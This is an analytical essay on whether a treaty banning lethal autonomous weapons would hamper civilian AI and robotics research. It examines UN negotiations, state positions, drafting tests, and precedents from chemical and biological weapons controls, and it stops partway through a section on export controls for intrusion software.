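# Would a ban on autonomous weapons hamper civilian AI and robotics research?

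## The proposed ban and the worry about civilian research

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Someone still decides to launch it, but its sensors and programming then determine which vehicle or person it strikes, and when. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014. A recurring objection is that a ban would hold back useful civilian work that relies on the same sensors, software and robots.

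The weapons can include ones already in use. In 2018 delegates in Geneva heard about an anti-tank artillery round that had been in service for fifteen years, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The gunners choose only the target area. The round releases two munitions, which nobody can then call back. Each can scan a patch 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. It attacks a target if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself.

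States still disagree about whether a treaty should cover a round like that. They told the UN Secretary-General that they had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to his report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Several wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences. States also disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon has to contain artificial intelligence, so a ban on these weapons would not necessarily be a ban on military AI.

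The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. Any CCW state can take part, and so can observer states and non-governmental organisations. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single state can block one.

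### What kind of ban

People use "ban" for several different proposals, and they would touch a research laboratory to very different degrees.

A total ban covers every stage of a weapon's life, from development to use. In 2013 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scientists and other scholars, proposed a convention whose members would promise not to "develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer, broker transfer, or use" weapons that can choose and engage targets autonomously. This wording is quoted from an opponent of the ban, Groves (2015), in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.'s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

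A ban on use alone would restrict much less than one that also covered development and production. China announced in April 2018 that it wanted a ban on use, and its delegation told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it did not support banning development or production. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The two announcements are consistent, because a ban on use would not restrict research in any laboratory, including military ones.

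Most diplomatic effort has since gone into the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for "specific prohibitions and restrictions" in October 2023, as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). By 2024 the approach had broad support in the GGE, though Russia insisted it was premature, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The GGE chair's drafts since 2024, known as the rolling text, also combine prohibitions with restrictions.

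In any of these schemes, the word "develop" matters most for civilian research. A finished weapon is easy to tell from a delivery robot, but a half-finished one may be some code, a camera and a set of training images, all of which a civilian project could also use.

### The technology they share

Dual-use technology, such as object recognition, has both civilian and military uses. The British Brimstone missile searches for targets while in flight and, according to Groves, strikes only armoured vehicles that match a programmed signature, ignoring cars and buses. A driverless car also has to distinguish between kinds of vehicle, but it does so to avoid hitting them. The two systems differ in their data, their hardware and, most importantly, how they use the results, but an advance in classifying shapes from sensor readings could help both.

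Technology also moves from civilian industry to the military. Mary Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, told the GGE in 2018 that the civilian world dominated artificial intelligence, and that military establishments were therefore asking companies for help with algorithms. A rule on the technologies used to build autonomous weapons would therefore cover technologies held mostly by civilians.

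### How the worry entered the record

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE discussed this concern at its first meeting, in November 2017. The group concluded that, because the technologies have both civilian and military uses, its work "should not hamper progress in or access to civilian research and development", or civilian use.

A year later the group drew up a list of possible guiding principles and changed the wording. In 2019 it stopped calling them "possible", and the CCW states adopted eleven principles that November. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reprints them from the GGE's report. Under principle (j), the discussions and any resulting policy measures "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies".

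Principle (j) supports opponents of a ban less than it might seem to. It sets a condition for any measure, including a ban, but does not establish that a ban would fail it. A state can consistently accept the principle and want a total ban. The states also affirmed all the principles without prejudice to later discussions, so agreeing did not weaken any state's position.

In the same 2019 report, the experts concluded that nobody should restrict research on autonomous technologies solely because weapons could incorporate them. This is more precise and more useful than principle (j). It makes up for the shift from "research and development" to "peaceful uses", which looks like a loss for researchers because a laboratory might not have a use to point to yet.

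Broader wording later appeared in a chair's summary of the group's 2020 session, finished in April 2021. One of its possible elements for consensus was that states should not hamper "civilian and military research and development" on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS. The group could not agree on a substantive report that year. The safeguard for civilian laboratories would have come close to protecting weapons programmes too, and it is hard to see how a ban on developing these weapons could coexist with an unqualified promise not to hamper military research on them.

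### Which states object, and to what

Russia has argued for years that work on LAWS could hamper civilian research. In a statement at the 2017 meeting, quoted by Defense One (2017), it said it was "hardly acceptable" for this work to restrict the benefits of autonomous technologies, which it called "the future of humankind". The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) warned against hasty decisions that could hinder technological progress, and asked for assurance that research in peaceful robotics and AI would not suffer. In 2024 the Russian Federation required that a definition of LAWS not be open to being read as limiting such research.

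Russia opposes any binding instrument, and there is little reason to think the worry about civilian research is why. It gave that warning two sentences in an eighteen-paragraph paper in 2021. Russia mainly argues that existing international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, already suffices. An unnamed attendee at the 2017 meeting told Defense One that "the Russians are not interested in making progress on this." Russia may be stalling, but its warning about civilian research could still be correct.

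In the 2021 paper, Russia rejects a moratorium on LAWS "and the technologies used to create them". This is broader than the moratorium calls described in the 2018 and 2019 GGE summaries, which concern the weapons and do not mention the underlying technologies. A moratorium that did cover those technologies would obviously damage civilian research.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) argued that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine legitimate defence, and even countries' "rights to use relevant technologies peacefully". But it also proposed banning weapons that meet all five of these criteria: they carry a lethal payload, operate without human control during the entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn beyond what humans expect. Few militaries could want such a weapon. So China uses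 the worry about civilian uses to argue for a very narrow ban, with national regulation of everything else. The paper also asked states for more self-restraint in research and development, which is in some tension with China's earlier insistence on banning only use.

Other governments have raised this concern without opposing a ban because of it. Acheson (2017), in *Confronting reality*, a campaigner's account of the first day of the 2017 meeting, reports that Iraq wanted a prohibition and urged that it not hamper peaceful uses. A ban could include a safeguard for those uses. Japan said it was not easy to draw the line between civilian and military uses of autonomy, which is more a difficulty in drafting a ban than a reason to reject one. India warned more generally against rushing to regulate with an incomplete understanding of the technology. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly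 developing countries, supported a new binding instrument, though it did not specifically call for a ban.

Chile's delegation answered the objection by pointing out that almost all military technology has civilian uses, so dual use could hardly stop states from prohibiting a weapon.

### Think tanks and companies

Two prominent papers against a ban contain surprisingly little about the worry over civilian research. Groves wants Congress to fund autonomous technology, and he writes that "a preemptive ban or moratorium on such research is against U.S. interests." He is concerned with national security and does not discuss civilian laboratories. He argues that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war and will make American forces more effective.

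Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major writing in her own name, opposes a ban in the 2018 World Economic Forum article *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She thinks a prohibition is "not the simple solution it appears to be" because states cannot agree on what they are worried about, because well-designed automation can help soldiers obey the law, and because existing law already rules out the systems that people fear most. These reasons could all be right even if a ban did no harm to civilian research.

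If a ban would hamper civilian research, companies would be among the first affected. Yet in 2017 heads of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the UN to warn that autonomous weapons threatened to become a "third revolution in warfare", as Lawfare recounts. At the GGE meeting that November, a panel of six experts included speakers from DeepMind, Tata Consultancy Services and the South African firm BotsZA. Cuba, which favoured a binding instrument, asked the panel whether a ban would necessarily interfere with peaceful uses of AI. By Acheson's account, the panellists seemed to agree that it would not. This is weak evidence of the industry's view, because it comes from one panel and companies had less military AI business at stake in 2017 than they do now.

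### The argument, premise by premise

Diplomats have mostly asserted the objection in a sentence or two, without spelling it out. Put in full, it needs three premises:

1. Civilian work and weapons work share technology.
2. A ban would reach that shared technology, by its terms or by its side effects.
3. The resulting loss to civilian research would be substantial.

Hardly anyone disputes that autonomous weapons and civilian robotics share technology. Chile readily acknowledged this. But the overlap alone proves very little, because it would count equally against nearly every weapons treaty.

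The main disagreement is over how a ban on autonomous weapons would affect civilian research. Its terms could cover civilian work if the drafters listed technologies instead of weapons, or defined the weapons so loosely that the definition included ordinary tracking software. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022), for example, loosely described the campaign against these weapons as seeking to prohibit "research and development of these emerging technologies". In context the phrase refers to the weapons, but a worried engineer could understandably read it more broadly. Advocates of a ban reply that a narrowly drawn rule about weapons would not restrict civilian work.

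Even a perfectly drafted rule might have side effects. Spillover is the burden that a rule aimed at weapons places on civilian work, for instance through export controls that a government adopts to enforce it. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful work because they fear or misjudge the reach of a rule. Careful drafting can reduce both but cannot rule them out, since they depend on officials, universities and insurers who took no part in the negotiations.

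Some extra paperwork for a few laboratories would be a burden, but not a reason to abandon a treaty. A serious estimate of the loss to civilian research would also have to consider that a ban might shrink military budgets from which that research now benefits, or might free researchers for other work. The 2017 conclusion and principle (j) express a wish that no harm occur, but offer no evidence of how much would.

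### After the 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, Jurist reported. The CCW has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to prevent a mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts a majority in support, although according to Jurist the 98 include states that are merely open to negotiating. Jurist's account of the conference does not mention the objection that a ban would hamper civilian research. It reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural points and maintained that existing law was adequate.

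The conference approved a two-year mandate for the GGE to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. The choice matters for laboratories because a non-binding framework could not by itself make any research unlawful, though governments and funders might still act on it.

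## What a ban on developing autonomous weapons would forbid

Human Rights Watch (2016) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on the development, production and use of autonomous weapons in a report that answered sixteen criticisms. The fifteenth was that a ban on development would impede valuable advances in autonomous technology, such as self-driving cars.

The report quotes critics who feared that a ban would cover any "technologies or components of automation that could lead to" autonomous weapons. It cites *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 paper by two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman. A ban with that wording would severely damage civilian research, because almost any advance in cameras, maps or machine learning could eventually lead to a weapon.

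Anderson and Waxman, however, seem to have been worried mainly about military research. Waxman introduced the paper in Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems* by warning that a ban risked losing automation that "might make the use of force more precise". Their New Republic article, *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, mentions driverless cars and robotic surgery only as signs that automation is improving and will spread to weapons. A ban on developing these weapons would stop some of the military research they want to protect in both pieces.

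Human Rights Watch replied that a ban would cover research and development only on technology that is usable "exclusively for fully autonomous weapons" or "explicitly intended for use in such weapons". It used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that select and fire on targets without meaningful human control. The ban would not cover civilian robots or remote-controlled armed drones.

These two tests come from Human Rights Watch, a campaigner describing a treaty that had not been written. In the same report, it notes that states usually settle detailed definitions last, and that negotiators of the 1997 landmine treaty were still debating theirs at the final conference. A sceptic could therefore accept that the two tests are harmless and still worry about what states would sign.

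The main advocates now ask for less than a total ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons aimed at people and requires meaningful human control over the use of force. It proposes no rule on research. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly, and restrict the development and use of the rest. It also argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

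### Technology, design or purpose

Drafters could draw the line in three ways, and the choice matters more to civilian laboratories than the word "ban" does.

A treaty could list forbidden technologies, such as software that recognises people from the air with more than a certain accuracy. Officials could apply this rule easily, since they would only have to test the software. But it would also stop mountain rescuers from using drones with that software to look for lost hikers. Neither Stop Killer Robots nor the ICRC asks for this kind of ban.

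A second option is to look at what a weapon's makers designed it to do. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as "their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The protocol does not cover blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers. A laser rangefinder bright enough to blind someone stays lawful because its makers designed it to measure distance.

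Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, often cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. It is a weaker precedent for a ban on development, because it prohibits only the use and transfer of the weapons, not their development or production. Its terms did not restrict research in laser laboratories, but that gives robotics laboratories little reassurance about a treaty that does cover development.

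The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer precedent. Its members undertake never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons". Under its purpose test, toxic chemicals count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include "industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes". The convention therefore forbids using phosgene to kill soldiers, as armies did in the First World War, but allows manufacturers to keep using it to make plastics.

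The convention's exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so stated intent is not enough. A company that holds tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients and makes no product from them would have to explain why. Quantity is no such guide for software, because one copy of a program is enough to equip a thousand drones. An investigator would need other evidence, such as who paid for the program, what its developers trained it to recognise, and whether they connected it to a firing mechanism.

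Human Rights Watch's proposal combines two of these approaches. Its exclusive-use test is based on the technology, and its intent test is a purpose test without the check on quantities.

### Four projects

The exclusive-use test would cover very little. Human Rights Watch itself observes that weapons under human control can track targets with technology comparable to that of a fully autonomous weapon. A component is not exclusive to autonomous weapons if it also works in a drone that waits for a person's approval. Perhaps only the code that sends a target straight from the recognition software to the gun would meet the test. What the ban forbids would therefore depend almost entirely on intent, as four examples show.

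The ban would clearly not forbid developing a pedestrian detector for cars. Engineers train a neural network on street scenes until it can pick out people in a camera image, and the car brakes if one of them is in its path. The detector has an obvious civilian use, and its makers do not intend it for a weapon. They could even publish it knowing that an army could download it, since foreseeing a misuse is different from explicitly intending it. If an army then wired the detector to a gun, the army would be developing a weapon, not the engineers.

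A company might build a navigation system that lets a delivery drone fly without GPS by matching its camera's view against a stored map. The system helps between tall buildings, where satellite signals are unreliable, and armies want it because their enemies jam GPS. This work is clearly lawful, and it would stay lawful if the company sold the system for use in some weapons, such as a missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer. That missile does not select its own target, so making it harder to jam does not make it autonomous in the relevant sense. The legal position changes if the buyer is building a drone that chooses its own targets and says so in the contract. The company would then be developing a component explicitly intended for an autonomous weapon, although the component itself does no targeting.

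An academic dataset of military vehicles is harder to classify. Suppose a university group collects thousands of photographs of tanks and labels each with the model. Analysts could use the images to count wrecked vehicles in pictures of a war, and software trained on them could help a human operator avoid mistakes. The dataset is therefore not exclusive to autonomous weapons, which leaves only the intent test. The ban would cover the project if the group had promised in its grant application to train a munition to hunt tanks, but not if it had promised better image recognition, even if the files were identical. A real application might well refer to "automatic target recognition", which can mean software that advises a person or software that replaces one, so somebody would have to read the correspondence to find out which the group meant.

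The last example is a company that makes four-legged robots for inspecting factories and receives an order from an army. If the army wants the robots to carry supplies, they are not weapons. If it wants to mount guns on them that soldiers aim and fire remotely, Human Rights Watch would leave them outside the ban. If it wants the robots to find and shoot people by themselves, the ban would clearly cover adapting them, but the factory model would remain lawful.

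In an awkward case, an army orders a robot with a gun mount and an interface through which any program can fire the gun, but doesn't mention that it plans to write a program to do so. The company explicitly intends to supply a remote-controlled weapon, but it has supplied nearly everything an autonomous one needs.

The two tests leave open whose intention should count. A funder, a professor and a doctoral student can have different ideas of what a project is for. If the funder's intention is enough, the student could be working on a banned weapon without knowing it. If only the researchers' intentions count, the funder can get round the ban by not telling them what the project is for.

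According to Human Rights Watch, states would promise not to contract specifically for the development of fully autonomous weapons, and not to take steps to convert other technology into them. This puts the duty on the government that orders the weapon, which is much better for students doing research. The rules for private projects would still depend on how each country wrote the treaty into its own law.

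The intent test is also in tension with another of Human Rights Watch's arguments. The organisation prefers a ban to regulation partly because regulators would have to judge whether each use complied with the rules. A test of explicit intent would require the same kind of judgement about research projects.

### Weapons work under a civilian label

A narrow test protects civilian researchers, but also people who only claim to be civilian researchers. A firm could develop a drone that picks out a moving car, follows it through trees and closes to within a metre, and sell it for filming rallies. Attaching an explosive might take a few days, but until that happened the firm would not have developed a weapon under either test.

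The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) cites reporting from Ukraine that cheap, widely available components have made it possible for local start-ups to develop autonomous weapons.

Negotiators could cover the drone firm by replacing "explicitly intended" with a phrase such as "foreseeably useful", but that would also cover the pedestrian detector and the tank photographs. Any change that makes the test catch more disguised weapons work will also make it catch more genuine civilian work, which is the critics' best argument against a ban on development.

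In their New Republic article, Anderson and Waxman expect autonomy in weapons to arrive gradually, as the human role shrinks from full command to oversight. A state could develop every part of an autonomous weapon for a system that needs a person's approval to fire, then remove that requirement in a software update. No single project would have created the autonomous weapon.

Advocates reply that the decisive step is integrating the technology into a weapon. In *Target profiles*, a paper for the British disarmament group Article 36, Moyes (2020) describes an autonomous weapon as a process with three parts: sensors collect data, a computer analyses the data, and the system applies force if certain conditions hold. A driverless car also uses sensors and computer analysis, but it responds by braking instead of firing. A rule about connecting analysis to force would not restrict the sensors or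 the analysis, however advanced they became.

This reply is convincing for civilian research but is a weaker defence of the ban's effectiveness, because with a cheap drone the integration may be quick and easy to hide. However, an army needs more than one working prototype. It has to test the weapon with live munitions, buy it in quantity and train soldiers to use it, all of which would be hard to disguise as rally filming.

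Human Rights Watch warns that "it is difficult to stop technology once large-scale investments have been made", yet its own narrow test would allow much of that investment. It still thinks a prohibition on development is worth having "even if it is a narrow one", because it would stigmatise the work and stop governments from openly ordering it. If negotiators accept a narrow prohibition, it will let through more weapons development than a broad one would, but this will not burden civilian laboratories.

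### What the UN drafts would forbid

The GGE's drafts have been more modest than the 2016 proposal. The July 2024 draft, reprinted in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), explicitly excluded "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from its definition. Article 36, which wants a treaty, agreed with the exclusion.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, omits that sentence. It says an autonomous weapon must be a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The omission makes little legal difference, because a delivery robot contains no weapon, and a camera or a piece of software is not combined with one. But an engineer or university lawyer worried about the ban would probably have preferred to keep the sentence.

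Under the December draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" certain autonomous weapons. The list does not include developing them, and the restriction applies only to weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law.

The same paragraph would let states keep a minimum number of the unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures. This partly answers Anderson and Waxman's complaint that a ban could stop states from researching defences. The draft has no clause on civilian research. It hardly needs one, because a ban on manufacturing these weapons wouldn't affect a laboratory that makes no weapons.

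Under other provisions of the draft, states must take the prohibitions into account in the "design, development, and use of LAWS", and should review a weapon's legality while studying and developing it. These provisions assume that states will continue to develop autonomous weapons.

Even the limit on manufacturing was dropped. On 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that Austria said had "contained manufacturing and other issues". It was very probably the successor to the December paragraph. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion,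 which had nothing to do with civilian research.

The next day the chair stated for the record that the definition depended on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to another United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. Nigeria had praised the definition as "functional, and technologically neutral", according to a further United Nations transcript.

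Civilian developers would rather have officials judge their products by purpose, but the capability wording would not cover an unarmed drone, because the capability includes engaging a target. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the June 2026 draft still required "one or more weapons". Under the capability wording, the four-legged robot with the gun becomes an autonomous weapon once the army has written its firing program, and the purpose the company designed it for is no excuse.

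The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it to states the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and summarised the agreed elements: the definition, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention manufacturing or any safeguard for peaceful uses, though a summary could easily omit a short clause.

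Before the report was adopted, Türkiye's delegation stated its understanding that nothing in it should affect states' ability "to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities". Türkiye would have had less reason to say this if the text already contained a clear clause to that effect. The statement does not bind other states, and "legitimate" is much broader than "civilian". The Future of Life Institute lists a Turkish company, STM, among the known makers of autonomous weapons.

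The chair suggested that the deleted paragraph might return in future negotiations, and the GGE is due to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Civilian researchers would have grounds for concern if the drafters brought the paragraph back, added "develop" to its list, and kept a definition based on capability alone. It would then be unclear when an unfinished system with no weapon attached counted as an autonomous weapon under development. An exemption for peaceful purposes, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would remove most of that doubt.

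## How weapons rules can burden research they do not forbid

An exemption for peaceful purposes would keep peaceful research lawful, but that research could still become slower and more expensive. Governments might add measures to the ban, such as inspecting robotics laboratories or requiring a licence before staff share code with a colleague abroad. Even without such measures, a laboratory might drop a project because nobody could tell its staff whether the ban covered it.

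### Inspections of civilian chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test keeps ordinary chemistry lawful, but inspectors have been visiting civilian factories under the convention since 1997. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Those in Schedule 1, such as nerve agents, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Governments collect figures from everyone who works with these chemicals and declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of the declared sites. Governments also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

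By the end of August 2025, the inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industry in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The usual programme was 241 visits a year, but it has presumably shrunk, since the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports "restoring" that number.

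British officials deal with about 350 organisations a year under the Chemical Weapons Act, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The law covers universities as well as companies, and the government asks for figures on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals however small the amount. Laboratories therefore face paperwork, but mostly not inspections. Inspectors came to Britain five times in 2025. Two visits were to the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and the other three were to plants making unlisted organic chemicals, a type of production that 66 organisations had declared. A university chemist working with a few grams is well below the tonnages that bring inspectors to such a plant.

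Industry seems to have accepted the system. When the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection, it credited the cooperation of the global chemical industry, Diplomat Magazine reported. In 2025 the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site in Britain, and no inspection there left an unresolved issue. Inspectors have reasons to speak well of the companies they visit, though, and the number of inspections doesn't show how much staff time companies spend on declarations. Still, companies have not faced the treaty's most intrusive measure, the short-notice "challenge" inspection. Any member can demand one in any other member's territory, but none ever has.

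### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. States spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them the United States could not support it.

Part of his objection concerned commercial secrets. In his speech, reprinted in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of a company's market, and that its equipment layout could reveal why it was more efficient than its rivals. He added that competitors could make unfounded allegations that a company could refute only at some cost. Biotechnology and drug companies had been among the protocol's most powerful opponents before the announcement, according to Democracy Now!'s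 *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biological Weapons*.

Mahley's more basic complaint was that the visits would not catch anyone. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so relatively few plants make them and those plants are recognisable. But almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites.

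Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that over 50 of the roughly 55 states involved wanted to use the chair's text as the basis for agreement. Those states presumably thought the risk to their own companies was tolerable.

Robotics is more like biology than chemistry in how hard it would be to inspect for weapons work. Any group with cameras and ordinary computers could write targeting software, without the tanks for corrosive chemicals that can reveal a chemical weapons program. Inspectors would have to read the code of a huge number of companies, many of which own nothing more valuable than their code, and could still miss a copy on a laptop. These inspections would severely burden civilian work and achieve so little that governments would be unlikely to agree to them.

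The United States did not conclude that the ban on biological weapons should end. Mahley said the same day that the convention's 143 members were still bound by it and still had to punish violators at home (USINFO, 2001). At a conference that winter, the United States proposed voluntary national measures instead of inspections, according to *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*. The worry about spillover thus helped defeat the inspections, but the ban stayed in place.

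Negotiators on autonomous weapons could leave inspections out from the start. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no compliance measures and that states regularly respect it. The agreed elements that the GGE's chair listed in September 2026 did not include inspections.

### Checking the shot instead of the software

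Gubrud and Altmann's paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control sets out the total ban that the group proposed in 2013. They wanted verification, but they thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software had no autonomous mode, and expected states to refuse such an intrusive check anyway. They proposed instead to check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it.

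Suppose an officer fires a missile from a remotely piloted drone. The console would save what was on the officer's screen, a video of the officer's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the officer and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record, and a tamper-proof device on the console would store the time and a "hash", a short code computed from the record. If anyone later changed even a single bit of the record, its hash would no longer match the stored one. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.

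A second glass box, on the drone, would receive the code from the console and log the moment of firing. The order to fire would have to come before the shot. An international organisation would periodically collect the codes, which are hashes that reveal nothing about the attack by themselves. If someone alleged that the drone had chosen its own target, the organisation could ask the state for the full record and check it against the hash.

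The scheme has obvious gaps. Gubrud and Altmann call it a sketch and concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but it doesn't show that the officer thought about the target. A state could also cheat by using weapons it had never registered.

This would burden civilian laboratories about as little as verification could, though, because the boxes would be on weapons and military consoles and nobody would need to read a university's code. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), a follow-up post written with Altmann, suggests a heavier burden by adding routine inspections of facilities that develop or test "remotely operated or nearly autonomous systems". In context these are weapons, so the inspectors would visit arms companies, and perhaps a university group building part of an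 armed drone under a military contract. If a treaty copied the phrase without specifying weapons, they would also inspect makers of delivery drones.

### Controls on access: the case of dangerous pathogens

A ban on transferring autonomous weapons would require some export controls, at least on finished weapons. The GGE's December 2025 draft contained such a ban, though the chair has very probably since deleted it. Civilian researchers would notice little unless governments also controlled components, software or data.

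The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from trading Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with the four states outside it (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan), even if the buyer wants them for civilian research. A similar clause on robotics components in an autonomous weapons treaty would be far more damaging if the United States stayed out, because members would cut themselves off from American suppliers. They therefore seem unlikely to agree to such a clause.

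American biology shows how expensive access controls can become. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law of 2002 restricted who could possess "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories had to register and staff had to pass security checks. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of the effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover, as a control. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding:

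| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

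Even this may overstate the effect. Morse objects that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive under any rules, and universities were also charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. Morse is not neutral, since he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to run the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed its first version. But his objections are reasonable, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

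Researchers' accounts strongly suggest that the laws had some effect. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an American army laboratory, told Grant that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter the most secure laboratories, but that new staff now needed six to nine months before they could even train in a less secure one. Her laboratory was subject to extra army rules, so not all of this delay came from the two laws.

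The field did not shrink, however. Funding and the number of papers both rose after the attacks of 2001. Scientists did not leave in large numbers, and collaboration within the United States did not suffer, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). Joint papers with foreign scientists became more common in Ebola research but, surprisingly, rarer in the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

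The select agent laws were a response to terrorism, above all the anthrax letters of 2001, and not a weapons ban. The United States had been bound by the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, decades before it tightened its laboratory rules. Morse notes that Germany, under the same convention, passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001 and relied on its existing safety rules. The Dias study can show that controls on access may make lawful research much more expensive, even while the number of papers rises. It cannot show that a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to such controls. They would also be harder to apply to software, because copies of a dataset are harder to keep track of than vials in a locked laboratory.

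### Controls on exports: the case of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods for which exporters need a licence. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law. In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after repressive governments had used Western surveillance tools against dissidents. Britain and France had negotiated the addition.

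The definition depended on what the code did. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, it covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Wassenaar members controlled the products used to operate this software and the technology used to develop it, but not the software itself.

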